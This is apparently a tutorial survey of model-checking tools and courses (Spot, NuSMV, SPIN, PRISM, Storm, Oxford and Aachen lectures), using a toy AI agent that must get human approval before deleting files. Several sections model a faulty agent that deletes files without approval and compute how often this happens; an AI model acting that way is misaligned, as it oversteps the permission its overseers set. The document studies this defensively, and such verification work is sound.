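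When combining two Büchi automata by hand, pairing their states and requiring both to accept at once can miss traces that both automata accept. Kupferman gives two automata that accept the same single trace, but one is in its accepting state at even positions and the other at odd positions, so this method finds nothing. Making two copies of the pairs and switching between them fixes this by letting the automata take turns accepting. The problem does not arise in the agent example because a plain model has no accepting states.

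The deletion rule has several plausible versions, and a separating trace shows how each differs from ¬d W a:

| Other version | Separating trace | ¬d W a | Other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬d U a | ∅ ∅ ∅ … | true | false |
| G(d → a) | {a} {d} ∅ ∅ … | true | false |
| (¬d W a) ∧ G(d → X(¬d W a)) | {a} {d} ∅ {d} ∅ … | true | false |

The first row shows the difference between until and weak until. If a and d are the only propositions, the only trace that separates these two formulas is the one where neither ever holds, so any correct tool must return it. In the second row, approval comes one step before deletion, which is how the agent normally works. G(d → a) requires approval at the same step as the deletion, so it would reject every deletion by the sound agent. The third row is the familiar case of a second deletion without its own approval, which the longer formula forbids.

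All three alternatives are stronger than ¬d W a, so every trace they accept also satisfies it. A learner who tests only this direction could therefore conclude that the formulas are equivalent.

A learner who notices the problem with the second deletion may try to fix it by putting G in front, which gives G(¬d W a). Spot would show that this is equivalent to G(d → a). G requires ¬d W a to hold at every position, and where the agent deletes, ¬d W a holds only if an approval occurs at the same position. Leaving out G is a common mistake, but adding it here makes a correct agent fail.

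Spot can also expose the repaired formula's assumption that each deletion lasts exactly one step. A formula is stutter-invariant if its truth never changes when we repeat a label in a trace or remove a repetition. The repaired formula is not. It accepts {a} {d} ∅ ∅ … and rejects {a} {d} {d} ∅ ∅ …, where the deletion takes two steps. Spot's online tool tests for this and shows a pair of traces like these. This version works for deletions of any length:

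(¬d W a) ∧ G(d → (d W (¬d ∧ (¬d W a))))

It allows a deletion to continue, but once the deletion stops, it forbids another until a new approval. The two formulas agree on every trace in which no deletion lasts more than one step.

Comparing two formulas can show that they differ, but the learner still has to decide which is right. The learner also needs a second formula, and if both are written with the same wrong idea, they may be equivalent and both wrong. Spot 2.16 added autwords, a tool that avoids the need for a second formula by listing traces that a single automaton accepts, within limits on the length of the beginning and the loop. In a demonstration notebook from Spot (2026), a formula with three propositions gives 24 entries when neither part is longer than two steps, though some are the same trace written differently. A learner can go through such a list and ask whether the rule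 should allow each trace. This is the search for unwanted behaviour that people in the capture-the-flag studies mostly failed to make, but here the software supplies the traces to check.

### Checking a trace or a small model in the browser

Spot's online toolset needs no installation. *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, by Duret-Lutz, describes its four tabs, which translate a formula into an automaton, simplify a formula, compare two formulas, and study a formula. The study tab reports a formula's properties, including its place in a standard classification of temporal properties that has safety properties as one of its classes. This helps someone who writes rules for agents tell whether a monitor can enforce a rule by blocking a call.

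Duret-Lutz suggests exercises such as finding a shorter formula equivalent to (a R (a U b)) W b. Here R is release, which requires its right-hand side to stay true until both sides are true together, or forever. The student can translate the formula, notice that the automaton looks like the one for a U b, and confirm in the compare tab that the two formulas are equivalent.

The compare tab can also check whether a single trace satisfies the learner's formula. We first write a formula that is true of that trace and no other. For {a} {d} ∅ ∅ …, with a and d as the only propositions, this is (a ∧ ¬d) ∧ X(d ∧ ¬a) ∧ X X G(¬a ∧ ¬d). If this formula implies the learner's formula, the trace satisfies the learner's formula.

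The same method handles a whole model, as long as each state has its own label. The sound file-deleting agent becomes the conjunction of these formulas:

| Part of the model | Formula |
|---|---|
| At most one proposition is true at a time | G(¬(r ∧ a) ∧ ¬(r ∧ d) ∧ ¬(a ∧ d)) |
| The agent starts in idle | ¬r ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬d |
| idle leads to waiting | G((¬r ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬d) → X r) |
| waiting leads to waiting or approved | G(r → X(r ∨ a)) |
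| approved leads to deleting | G(a → X d) |
| deleting leads to idle | G(d → X(¬r ∧ ¬a ∧ ¬d)) |

This conjunction implies ¬d W a. To introduce the fault, we change the fourth row to G(r → X(r ∨ a ∨ d)). The implication then fails, and one counterexample begins ∅ {r} {d}. The learner has now done a complete model check before learning any modelling language. The method becomes tedious at about ten states, which is a good time to move to a real model checker.

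### Notebooks, Python and the command line

Spot also has a Python interface for use in Jupyter notebooks, which are web pages that mix text, code and drawings of automata. The developers run a notebook server, spot-sandbox, which a learner can use without installing anything. In Python, `spot.are_equivalent("G(!d W a)", "G(d -> a)")` returns the answer to the question about adding G. The demonstration notebook also contains a four-line model checker. It negates the formula, builds the state space of a model written for SPIN, combines the state space with the automaton for the negated formula, and tests whether the result accepts any run. Reading this code is a good way to check one's understanding of the algorithm. The checker needs an extra program to read the model, and it returns only true or false unless the learner changes the last line to return a run that violates the formula.

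Spot's eighteen command-line tools suit people who want many examples. One tool generates random formulas, and another keeps those equivalent to a given formula. When Duret-Lutz asks for formulas equivalent to a U b, the output includes b W (a U b) and b U (a U b). A learner can work out why each one is equivalent to a U b. The formulas are random, so unlike the LTL Tutor's, they don't target particular misconceptions.

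Spot's home page lists 2.15.1, from April 2026, as the latest version, but release notes from Spot (2026) date version 2.16 to 3 September 2026, and the page on the command-line tools lists 2.16.3. The version matters for equivalence tests because 2.14.4, released in December 2025, fixed an 11-year-old error that could make the command-line test wrongly report two formulas as equivalent, according to release notes from Spot (2025). The package site Anaconda offers 2.14.5 for most Linux computers and newer Macs, but only 2.13.2, which still has the error, for Macs with Intel processors. It has no package for Windows, where the online tools are the easiest choice.

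### Finite traces in Spot

Spot's automata read infinite traces, so it handles LTLf by translation. Spot's *Working with LTL formulas with finite semantics* explains the method. It adds a proposition, *alive*, that is true during the session and false forever after it, and it changes each operator so that only the part with *alive* counts. The rule ¬d U a becomes

alive ∧ (¬d U (alive ∧ a)) ∧ (alive U G ¬alive)

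Without *alive* beside a, an approval after the end of the session would satisfy the rule. The translation is easy to get wrong. According to the same page, the paper that introduced it has a misprint in the clause for until, and a later paper corrects the misprint but omits the requirement that *alive* hold at the start. Version 2.16 uses a newer translation by default, so its output looks different.

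Since June 2025 Spot has also included ltlf2dfa, a tool that turns an LTLf formula directly into a finite automaton of the kind a run-time checker needs. Spot has no output format for finite automata, so the tool prints the result in the notation for Büchi automata, but the automaton still accepts a session if its last step is an accepting one.

The most dangerous difference for a learner is the meaning of X. In Spot, a plain X is weak next, and X[!] requires a next position. Using a plain X therefore reverses a result from the exercise about paying a refund exactly once per session. In Spot, ¬f U (f ∧ X G ¬f) accepts a session that ends with its only refund, and ¬f U (f ∧ ¬X F f) rejects it. Before trusting any LTLf tool, a learner should test X(true) on a trace with one position. If the result is true, X is weak.

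### What beginners find hard about Spot

Spot's main audience is researchers, and Duret-Lutz writes that research needs drive most new features. Its drawings of automata differ from those in textbooks. Baier and Katoen mark accepting states with a double circle, but Spot often marks edges instead, with small numbered dots, because this makes the automata smaller. If an automaton has several numbered sets, an accepting run must visit each of them infinitely often. For "infinitely often a and infinitely often b", Spot's introduction to its basic concepts shows a two-state automaton with two sets, while the smallest ordinary Büchi automaton has three states. A student who has drawn three states by hand may think one of the answers is wrong. The label 1 on an edge means "true", so the automaton can take that edge whichever propositions are true.

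Spot also writes traces differently from textbooks. In a textbook, {a} means that a is true and every other proposition is false. In Spot's output, d may be true or false at a position written `a`. To turn Spot's trace into a textbook trace, the learner has to choose a value for each proposition missing from a position.

Spot's biggest limitation is that it returns a separating trace without any explanation. A learner who thinks that U allows the awaited event never to come will see that ∅ ∅ ∅ … separates ¬d W a from ¬d U a, but may not know why ¬d U a is false on that trace. The learner can step through the trace in the LTL Tutor. Owl, another translator from LTL to automata, also has an online demonstration, but the latest release listed on its website is from October 2021.

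### Tools that check whole models

Once a model has more than a few states, it needs a language of its own. NuSMV describes a system by variables and the values they may take next. The faulty agent looks like this:

```
MODULE main
VAR s : {idle, waiting, approved, deleting};
ASSIGN
  init(s) := idle;
  next(s) := case
    s = idle     : waiting;
    s = waiting  : {waiting, approved, deleting};
    s = approved : deleting;
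    s = deleting : idle;
  esac;
DEFINE
  r := s = waiting;
  a := s = approved;
  d := s = deleting;
LTLSPEC ((!d) U a) | G (!d)
LTLSPEC G (r -> F a)
```

The first specification is the deletion rule. NuSMV has no weak until, so the learner has to write it as "until, or never". People who confuse until with weak until will go wrong here, because `(!d) U a` alone looks complete. Removing `deleting` from the choices for waiting gives the sound agent.

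SPIN's language, Promela, describes processes that run at the same time and send each other messages, so it suits several agents or an agent and a person. SPIN takes the automaton as a never claim, which describes behaviour that must never occur. *Growing an ω-Automaton Library* (Duret-Lutz, 2025) shows that Spot can write never claims, but Spot translates exactly the formula it receives, so the learner has to supply the negation, !(!d W a). Without the outer negation, SPIN would report the correct runs as errors. If the formula is written inside the Promela model instead, SPIN negates it automatically.

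TLA+ is Leslie Lamport's language for describing designs, mostly of distributed systems, in ordinary mathematics. Its formulas are stutter-invariant by construction and have no next or until operator. To state the deletion rule, users usually add a variable that records whether an approval has come, and require that it be true in every state where the agent is deleting. A run may stay in the same state forever unless the writer adds a fairness assumption, so a liveness requirement fails at first even for a sound agent. This can frustrate beginners, but it makes them state their assumption about the person who approves requests.

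Alloy and Forge, a related teaching tool, describe objects and the relations between them, such as which person may approve which deletion. Since version 6, Alloy has had temporal operators, including some about the past, so the deletion rule can be written `always (d implies once a)`. Both tools normally search only up to a chosen number of objects and a chosen length of run, so a longer run may still break the rule even if they find no counterexample. NuSMV covers runs of any length for a finite model.

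| Tool | Input language | Temporal logic | Learning material |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuSMV, and its successor nuXmv | variables and their next values | LTL and CTL | Huth and Ryan, chapter 3 |
| SPIN | Promela: processes and messages | LTL | Merz's tutorials |
| TLA+ tools | mathematical formulas, or PlusCal, which resembles a program | always, eventually, "leads to" and fairness | Lamport's free book and video lectures |
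| Alloy, Forge | objects and relations | LTL operators, with past operators | Tim Nelson's *Logic for Systems*, for Forge |

No study has compared how well beginners learn from these tools, so these recommendations are a matter of judgement. NuSMV is the best fit for most readers of this material because Huth and Ryan teach it, it covers both LTL and CTL, and the agent's four-row table translates into it almost line by line. SPIN is the better second tool for people who study several interacting agents. Alloy and Forge suit problems about permissions, where the difficult part is who may do what and the order of events is simple. TLA+ suits people who design systems themselves, but it lacks the until operator, which makes it a poor choice for practising the LTL formulas that rule checkers for agents use.

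## What do the PRISM and Storm tutorials teach?

Tools such as NuSMV and SPIN check whether a bad run exists. Probabilistic model checkers also calculate how likely such a run is. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists PRISM and Storm as the two main probabilistic model checkers. Both have free tutorials. PRISM's teaches a modelling language in eight parts and gives few answers. Storm's newest tutorial, from March 2026, works through one board game in Python and covers more advanced questions.

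### The eight parts of the PRISM tutorial

The index page from PRISM recommends starting with Knuth's die and taking the other parts in any order.

| Part | Kind of model | What a learner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Knuth's die | Markov chain | write a module, simulate it, ask for a probability or an average |
| Herman's algorithm | Markov chain | build a system from copies of one module and check every starting state |
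| Robot navigation | MDP | compute the best policy for a formula |
| Autonomous drone | MDP with uncertain probabilities | find a policy that is good in the worst case |
| Power management | continuous-time Markov chain | connect components and weigh costs against each other |
| Circadian clock | continuous-time Markov chain | simulate a model that is too large to solve |
| Contract signing | Markov chain | find a flaw in a protocol and compare repairs |
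| Dining philosophers | MDP | check a system under every possible order of moves |

The first part simulates a six-sided die with a fair coin. A PRISM module consists of variables and commands. The command `[] s=3 -> 0.5 : (s'=1) + 0.5 : (s'=7) & (d'=1);` applies when s is 3. With probability 0.5 it sets s to 1, and otherwise sets s to 7 and the die's value d to 1. The prime marks a variable's next value. The learner steps through runs in the simulator and then asks `P=? [ F s=7 & d=x ]`, the probability that the die ends on x.

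The probability of rolling a 1 can be worked out by hand. The first coin flip must lead to step 1, which happens with probability 1/2. The next flip leads to step 3 half the time, and step 3 either ends with a 1 or returns to step 1, with equal probability. If q is the probability of rolling a 1 from step 1, then q = 0.5(0.5 + 0.5q), so q = 1/3 and the overall probability is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Most models of agents that retry contain loops like this one.

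The learner then adds a reward of 1 per step and computes the average number of coin tosses, which the PRISM tutorial gives as 11/3. A common mistake is to ask for the average number of steps until the die shows a particular number, such as 6. That average is infinite because five runs in six end on a different number.

The same part compares exact results with estimates from simulated runs. With the default of 1,000 samples, an estimate of a probability of 1/6 is typically off by about 0.012. That error is acceptable for a die, but an event with probability 0.001 is absent from more than a third of such experiments.

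Herman's algorithm involves seven processes in a ring, each with one bit. A process has a token if its bit equals its left neighbour's. Processes with a token toss a coin for their next bit, and the others copy their neighbour. The system is stable when only one token is left. A lab version of this part (PRISM, 2015) includes a question about what a non-probabilistic model checker would report for the property that the system always becomes stable. It would report that the property is false, because from the state where all bits are equal, all seven coins could land the same way in every round. PRISM finds that the probability of becoming stable is 1. Similarly, the file-deleting agent could wait forever, but the probability of this was 0. The learner also removes the fixed starting state, so one check covers all 128 configurations.

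PRISM's *Robot navigation* tutorial introduces choice between actions. A robot moves on a grid of six squares, and the query `Pmax=? [ F "goal1" ]` gives the highest probability of reaching a goal under any policy, which PRISM calls a strategy. From the start, going south has a 0.4 chance of reaching a square from which the goal is certain, a 0.1 chance of reaching one from which the best probability is 0.5, and a 0.5 chance of ending in a dead end, so the best probability after going south is 0.45. Going east either reaches the square where the best probability is 0.5 or leaves the robot where it is, so the robot can keep trying east and reach the goal with probability 0.5. This is the highest possible, and PRISM can display the policy that achieves it.

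The next exercise adds a time limit and a hazard to avoid. The query is `Pmax=? [ !"hazard" U<=k "goal2" ]`, and the answers for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0.74 and 0.86. In one square the best move depends on the time left. With one move left, the robot should go west, which succeeds with probability 0.6. With two moves left, it should go east and then north, which succeeds with probability 0.9, compared with 0.84 for trying west twice. So the best policy has to take into account the number of steps left as well as the current square.

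PRISM's *Autonomous drone* tutorial models a drone that wind pushes off course on a 5 × 6 grid with obstacles. The probabilities are intervals that widen towards the right of the grid. The direct route passes close to an obstacle, while the detour goes through squares where the wind is less well known. Learners write their own policy as a second module that allows or forbids each action, then compare it with the best worst-case policy that PRISM finds. They also consider whether they would use the best policy for the worst case or the best policy for the best case in the real world.

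Two parts use continuous time, in which events happen at rates. The first models a disk drive that saves power by sleeping. A request arrives every 0.72 seconds on average and takes 0.008 seconds to serve, so the queue rarely grows unless the drive is asleep. The learner varies the queue length that wakes the drive and compares delay with energy use. PRISM's default method for long-run probabilities fails to converge on this model, so learners are told to use a different one. The second part models the biological clock in cells, and most quantities in it can go up to a million. This model is too large to solve, so its exercises use only simulation.

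The contract-signing part covers a protocol in which two parties, A and B, exchange secrets bit by bit so that neither gets ahead. The learner computes the probability of reaching a state in which B knows a pair of A's secrets but A knows no pair of B's, and finds that it is 1. PRISM's *Contract signing* explains that B can exploit this by quitting then, which the original analysis had not considered. The learner then models three improved versions. According to the tutorial, the first is fairer when the parties exchange few secrets but barely helps with many.

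The last part, PRISM's *The Dining philosophers problem*, uses an MDP differently from the robot example. Three philosophers share three forks, and each needs two to eat. The policy is the order in which they act, which nobody controls, so the algorithm must work for every order. PRISM confirms that if somebody is hungry, somebody eventually eats with probability 1, but it also finds that some orders can keep one particular philosopher hungry. The learner then fixes the algorithm by making the philosophers give way to neighbours who have waited longer.

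For research on AI agents, I would start with the part on the die, then do the ones on the robot, the philosophers and the drone, and leave the two continuous-time parts for later.

### A small agent, from start to finish

In this example, an agent asks a person for approval to delete files and gets it with probability 0.8. If no answer comes, the agent can delete the files anyway or ask again. Asking again returns it to the asking state with probability 0.95, but through a fault it deletes the files without approval with probability 0.05. The PRISM model has four states:

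```
mdp

module agent
  // 0 asking, 1 no answer, 2 approved, 3 deleted without approval
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [ask]    s=0 -> 0.8 : (s'=2) + 0.2 : (s'=1);
  [delete] s=1 -> 1 : (s'=3);
  [retry]  s=1 -> 0.95 : (s'=0) + 0.05 : (s'=3);
  [stop]   s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "unapproved" = s=3;

rewards "requests"
  [ask] true : 1;
endrewards
```

Two commands apply when s is 1, so the agent has a choice there. The words in square brackets name the actions. A second file contains the questions:

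```
Pmin=? [ F "unapproved" ]
Pmax=? [ F "unapproved" ]
```

The user can open both files in PRISM's graphical interface or run `prism agent.prism agent.props`.

The lowest probability comes from a policy that always asks again. Let x be the probability of an unapproved deletion from the asking state under this policy. The deletion needs a missing answer, with probability 0.2, and then either the fault or a later failure after asking again:

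x = 0.2(0.05 + 0.95x) = 0.01 + 0.19x

So 0.81x = 0.01 and x = 1/81, or about 0.0123. After a missing answer, asking again is the better choice because it leads to an unapproved deletion with probability 0.05 + 0.95/81, or about 0.062, compared with probability 1 for deleting anyway.

The highest probability is 0.2, from an agent that deletes the files the first time it gets no answer. A well-chosen policy can achieve 1/81, but if we don't know which policy the agent follows, we can promise only that the probability is at most 0.2. A safety claim about an untrusted agent should therefore use Pmax. PRISM returns false for `P<=0.05 [ F "unapproved" ]` because the bound must hold for every policy.

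The drone part's method of restricting a policy also works here. This module forbids the deliberate deletion:

```
module guard
  [delete] false -> true;
endmodule
```

Both modules have a `delete` action, so it can happen only if both allow it, and the guard never does. Pmax then falls from 0.2 to 1/81. The guard cannot stop the faulty deletion, because that deletion happens as part of `retry`.

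In this model, the safer agent makes more requests on average. `R{"requests"}max=? [ F s>=2 ]` gives 100/81, or about 1.23 requests, for the agent that always asks again, while the agent that deletes at once makes exactly one. The model leaves out the reasonable option of giving up after a missing answer. Adding that action lowers Pmin to 0, so the risk of 1/81 depends on which actions the modeller includes.

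### Value iteration and when it stops

PRISM uses value iteration rather than solving the equation for x as we did above. Value iteration starts from 0 and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. The table also shows this calculation starting from 1, as interval iteration does.

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.0119 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.01226 | 0.01912 |
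| 4 | 0.01233 | 0.01363 |
| 5 | 0.01234 | 0.01259 |

(PRISM updates each state separately, so it needs two steps for each round.)

The first number in the second column, 0.01, is the probability that the first request goes unanswered and the fault then deletes the files. The second is the probability of an unapproved deletion within two requests, and so on. Each number leaves out everything that could happen later, so value iteration from 0 always gives an estimate that is too low. A low estimate makes the agent look safer than it is when the event is bad, but it is cautious when the event is good, such as finishing a task.

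By default, PRISM stops when the largest relative change between two steps is below 0.000001, according to its manual. A small change does not always mean a small error. Stopping early does little harm in the example, though, because each change is 0.19 times the one before, so all the changes still to come add up to 0.19/(1 − 0.19), or about 0.23, times the last one.

This stopping rule gives inaccurate results when the values converge slowly. For the pending request that was equally likely to end in approval or refusal, an absolute threshold of 0.0001 gave 0.40 instead of 0.5. PRISM's default setting would report about 0.4995, which is good enough, though the relative error is still about 1,000 times the threshold.

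Baier, Klein and colleagues argue in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* that accuracy is critical because people use these numbers as guarantees of reliability, and they propose interval iteration as the remedy. After three rounds in the table, the user knows only that the true value is between 0.01226 and 0.01912, but those bounds are correct. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* also covers interval iteration. For small models, PRISM offers exact model checking, which avoids the accuracy problem. In the die and robot parts, beginners change the threshold from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁰ and watch the answer and the number of iterations change.

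### The Storm tutorial: a children's game in Python

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses First Orchard, a cooperative board game. Four trees have four pieces of fruit each. In each round, a player throws a six-sided die. Four sides each show a type of fruit, and the player picks a piece of that type if any is left. The fifth side shows a basket, and the player picks any one piece. The sixth shows a raven, and the raven moves one step closer to the orchard. The players win if they collect all the fruit before the raven has moved five steps.

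The tutorial builds the model in Stormvogel, a Python library. The learner writes one function that lists the actions available in a state and another that returns the possible next states with their probabilities. Stormvogel starts from the initial state and applies these functions until it finds no new states. This is easier than learning a new language for someone who knows Python, but the learner has to keep the model finite. A variable that counts rounds without a limit would produce infinitely many states, so Stormvogel has an adjustable limit on the number of states.

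Volk and colleagues start with a small version of the game that has two types of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away. It has 90 states, and the best policy wins with probability 0.5712. The full game has 22,469 states and a winning probability of 0.6314.

The small version is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the die shows the basket, two apples and one cherry are left, and the raven is two steps away. If the player takes the cherry, only apples remain. Each throw that changes the game then picks an apple with probability 2/3 or moves the raven with probability 1/3. The players win if they pick two apples before the raven moves twice, which has probability 4/9 + 8/27 = 20/27, or about 0.741. If the player takes an apple, one piece of each type remains. The next throw that changes the game picks a fruit with probability 3/4, which leaves one piece and a winning probability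 of 8/9. Otherwise the raven moves, and the winning probability is 1/2. The overall winning probability is therefore 3/4 × 8/9 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 19/24, or about 0.792. Both fractions match the tutorial's. Taking an apple is better because more sides of the die stay useful when both types remain.

The tutorial then asks other questions about the full game:

- The game lasts 20.88 rounds on average under the quickest policy and 22.34 under the slowest.
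- If the raven gets to within one step of the orchard, the players' best chance of winning is 0.3198.
- A multi-objective query finds the longest average game among policies that win with probability at least 0.6. It is shorter than 22.34 rounds, so a nearly optimal way of winning also limits how long the game can last.

### Getting a policy out of the model

The tutorial's section on policies is the most useful part for research on agents. Storm can return the best policy as a table that lists an action for each state, and the learner can then apply that policy to the MDP and check the resulting Markov chain against other properties. In Volk and colleagues' example, the policy that is best for winning the game collects all the cherries before the raven arrives with probability 0.7726, while a policy chosen only for collecting the cherries does so with probability 0.9121. Researchers can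 likewise take an agent's policy that does well on its task and compute how often it breaks a safety rule.

Volk and colleagues first tried to compress the policy, a table with thousands of rows, into a decision tree that a person could understand, but the tree had 15 layers. It was that deep because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions and because the tree could not test the facts that matter, such as which type has the most fruit left. They added those facts and used PAYNT, another tool, to search for a different good policy with a small tree, which took less than a minute. The resulting rule is to pick whichever fruit has the most pieces left, which agrees with the calculation above. The example shows that a policy can look complicated even when a simple one does equally well.

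### When the probabilities are uncertain

Volk and colleagues then replace the fair die's probability of 1/6 for each side with the interval from 5/36 to 7/36 (about 14% to 19%). The players can win with probability 0.7961 if the true probabilities are the most favourable in that range, but can guarantee at most 0.4315 if they are the least favourable. Volk and colleagues note that this small change to the die matters much more than the player's strategy.

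This is a concern for anyone who estimates probabilities from recorded runs. ProbGuard's estimate for the stove, based on 31 cases in 184 steps, has a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 22%, wider than the interval for the die. A model built from such estimates may need intervals throughout for its answers to be meaningful.

For the file-deleting agent, if the fault has probability f, the lowest probability of an unapproved deletion is f/(4 + f), which is 1/81 when f = 0.05. If we know only that f is between 0.01 and 0.1, this lowest probability is between 0.0025 and 0.0244, a roughly tenfold range. Storm can calculate such formulas for models with unknown parameters, but they grow quickly. Volk and colleagues describe the formula as very large even for the small game with 90 states.

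The last extension, the partially observable MDP, is for agents that cannot see the whole state, so the tool considers only policies based on what the agent has observed. In Orchard, hiding the amount of fruit on the trees makes no difference, because a player can remember what everyone picked. Volk and colleagues then let somebody steal fruit in secret before the game starts. A player who sees everything wins with probability 0.6657, and one who has to guess wins with probability 0.6599. No algorithm can solve all such problems exactly, so Storm returns a lower and an upper bound, which here are nearly identical. AI agents often lack information in the same way, for example when an approval was given but a tool failed to pass it on.

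### Settings and algorithms

The tutorial ends with the methods Storm uses to compute its answers. With the required precision loosened from 10⁻⁶ to 0.1, Storm gives a winning probability of 0.5815 instead of the correct 0.6314. The error of 0.05 is within what the user allowed, but Storm prints the result with 16 digits, and even the first decimal place is wrong. At the default precision, value iteration, policy iteration and optimistic value iteration agree to six decimal places on the full game, taking 0.015, 0.24 and 0.018 seconds respectively.

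Learners also write a model checker that uses a linear program, a set of inequalities that a standard solver handles. To find the highest probability of an unapproved deletion in our example, the program needs two unknowns, x for the asking state and y for the state after a missing answer. We minimise x + y subject to x ≥ 0.2y, y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0.05 + 0.95x. The solution is y = 1 and x = 0.2, as before. Each action contributes one inequality, so writing the program is a good way for learners to check their understanding of what a policy can do.

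### PRISM or Storm for a learner?

| | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | pre-built programs for the major operating systems | `pip install stormvogel stormpy`, or a Docker container |
| Interface | graphical, with a simulator and graphs; also a command line | Python, usually in notebooks |
| Input | the PRISM language | Python through Stormvogel, the PRISM language, or the exchange format JANI |
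| Documentation | a manual, the eight-part tutorial and many case studies | the 2026 tutorial, Stormvogel's notebooks and older videos |
| Speed | enough for learning | the main aim of its developers |

Storm reads PRISM models, and Volk and colleagues write all their queries in PRISM's notation. A learner who begins with PRISM can therefore use the same files in Storm later.

According to the introduction to Stormvogel, the Storm model checker is written in C++ and has a steep learning curve because it focuses on speed. Stormpy gives Python programmers access to Storm's internals. Stormvogel prioritizes ease of use. It draws models and results in a notebook and includes a tool that helps beginners construct queries. Stormvogel is still under active development, so examples may change between versions.

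Speed should not decide a beginner's choice between PRISM and Storm. Storm solved the full Orchard game in a few hundredths of a second, and beginners will rarely write a larger model by hand. For large models, both tools can store the transitions as decision diagrams. In Orchard, a diagram with 946 nodes replaces a list of 44,954 transitions. Storm can also merge states that behave identically, which shrinks the Orchard model by 95%.

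PRISM has more teaching material than Storm. Its developers reported over 400 case studies and 12 types of model in a presentation (PRISM, 2024). Storm's tutorials include three videos from 2020 with interactive notebooks, and slides and exercises from 2022. *Part 2* of the 2020 series uses the dining philosophers, which PRISM's tutorial also covers, so a learner can work through the problem in both tools and compare the answers.

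The current version, PRISM 4.11, came out on 9 October 2026. Its release notes list several changes that matter to learners. PRISM can now solve MDPs by linear programming and compute discounted rewards, which count later rewards for less, as most work on reinforcement learning does. One of its engines can return a run that shows why a property of the form "a bad state is never reachable" fails. PRISM can also export a policy together with the model it produces, which makes it easier to check the policy against other properties, as the Storm tutorial does with the cherries.

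I suggest starting with PRISM. Its simulator lets a learner step through a model without writing a program, and the first part of its tutorial requires less background than the Storm tutorial, which is written for readers who know what an MDP is. The die, the robot and the file-deleting agent are enough preparation for Storm. After that, Storm is the better choice for anyone who builds models from recorded runs in Python or needs to work with uncertain probabilities inside a larger program. Someone who wants the theory behind both will need a lecture course or chapter 10 of Baier and Katoen, since neither tutorial proves its algorithms correct.

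## Which courses can an outsider follow, and how long does competence take?

Someone outside a university can follow at least three substantial courses for free. An Oxford course covers probabilistic model checking. RWTH Aachen's course covers LTL and CTL from Baier and Katoen's textbook, and a video course from the Chennai Mathematical Institute covers much of the same material more gently.

A learner who already knows automata and probability needs roughly 70 hours to learn to write formulas, and roughly 220 to learn to model and check small probabilistic systems. A learner without that background needs about twice as long. These figures are estimates from course credits, page counts and a few assumptions, all stated below. Nobody has measured the actual hours.

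### Oxford's course on probabilistic model checking

The PRISM and Storm tutorials teach people to use the tools but leave out most of the theory. PRISM's *Lectures* page covers that theory in 19 sets of slides by Dave Parker, for a course of 20 lectures at Oxford. The slides closely follow chapter 10 of Baier and Katoen and a long tutorial paper, *Stochastic Model Checking*.

| Slides | Subject |
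|---|---|
| 1–7 | Markov chains, PCTL, PRISM, costs and rewards |
| 8–10 | models in continuous time |
| 11 | counterexamples, and models that behave alike |
| 12–14 | MDPs |
| 15–18 | long-run behaviour, automata, LTL on Markov chains and MDPs |
| 19 | compact storage of large models |

For research on AI agents, the core sets are 1 to 7 and 12 to 14, which are enough to calculate how likely an agent is to delete files without approval. Calculating the probability that every request is eventually approved, G(r → F a), also requires sets 16 to 18, because PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each probability bound.

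Oxford's course page for *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2021–22) says that students need no knowledge of probability or formal verification. By the end of the course, they should understand the theory and be able to apply the basic algorithms and analyse simple systems in PRISM. Alessandro Abate's first lecture for a later edition requires only basic computer science and mathematics.

That lecture also applies the theory to FireWire, a cable standard whose connected devices elect a leader. Sometimes two devices each send the other a request to become leader, and then each waits for a short or a long delay, picked at random, before it tries again. If they pick the same delay, they may clash again. PRISM verified that the clash ends with probability 1, on models of up to 170 million states.

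The slides come without exercise sheets. PRISM's developers recommend the PRISM tutorial as the practical part, so an outsider gets practice with the tool but little at calculating by hand.

Shorter versions are on the same site. PRISM's 2010 summer-school course has five 90-minute lectures and adds models with clocks. The site also has an 11-part version from 2007 and a three-part tutorial from 2013 on systems that mix discrete steps with continuous quantities. These are good previews, but the 7.5-hour summer-school course leaves almost no time for practice.

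### Courses on LTL and CTL

The most useful edition of Katoen's course for an outsider is RWTH Aachen's *Introduction to Model Checking* from 2015. Its page lists slides for 21 lectures and nine exercise sheets, each with a solution. Baier and Katoen's book has no solutions, so this is the best free source of solved exercises for it. Lectures 1 to 14 and the first seven sheets go from transition systems to the LTL model-checking algorithm. The remaining lectures cover CTL and when two models satisfy the same formulas. The course does not cover probability.

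The newer editions are less open. In the winter of 2025, RWTH Aachen taught two 90-minute lectures and one exercise class a week, and students needed at least half the points in online tests to sit the exam. The next edition also has a page, but RWTH Aachen keeps the material on its internal learning platform and warns that recordings from 2018 or earlier no longer match the lectures exactly. Someone studying alone can avoid the mismatch by pairing old recordings with old slides. RWTH Aachen's *Introduction to Model Checking* (2011) lists 23 recorded sessions, and the subjects listed for the first 11 are in nearly the same order as in 2015.

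In his opening lecture in 2019, Katoen told students that the course was about the theoretical foundations of model checking, "not its usage." The *Experience Report on an Inquiry-Based Course on Model Checking* (2019) finds this focus on theory common at universities, where time is short and tools are hard to get started with. A learner who follows Aachen's lectures therefore has to learn a tool separately.

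B. Srivathsan taught the Chennai course for NPTEL, an Indian programme of free online courses. The course has 12 units and introduces the model checker NuSMV in the second week, before students have met any temporal formulas. Later units explain finite automata from the beginning, then Büchi automata, LTL, CTL, binary decision diagrams and timing. The book is again Baier and Katoen's. Srivathsan's course page has the slides, NuSMV example files and assignment solutions.

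NPTEL's course is the easiest of the three to start, because its syllabus lists familiarity with basic algorithms and finite-state machines only as "preferable". The syllabus lists a rerun with an exam from January to April 2022. Anyone who doesn't need the exam can start at any time, because NPTEL offers the videos for download.

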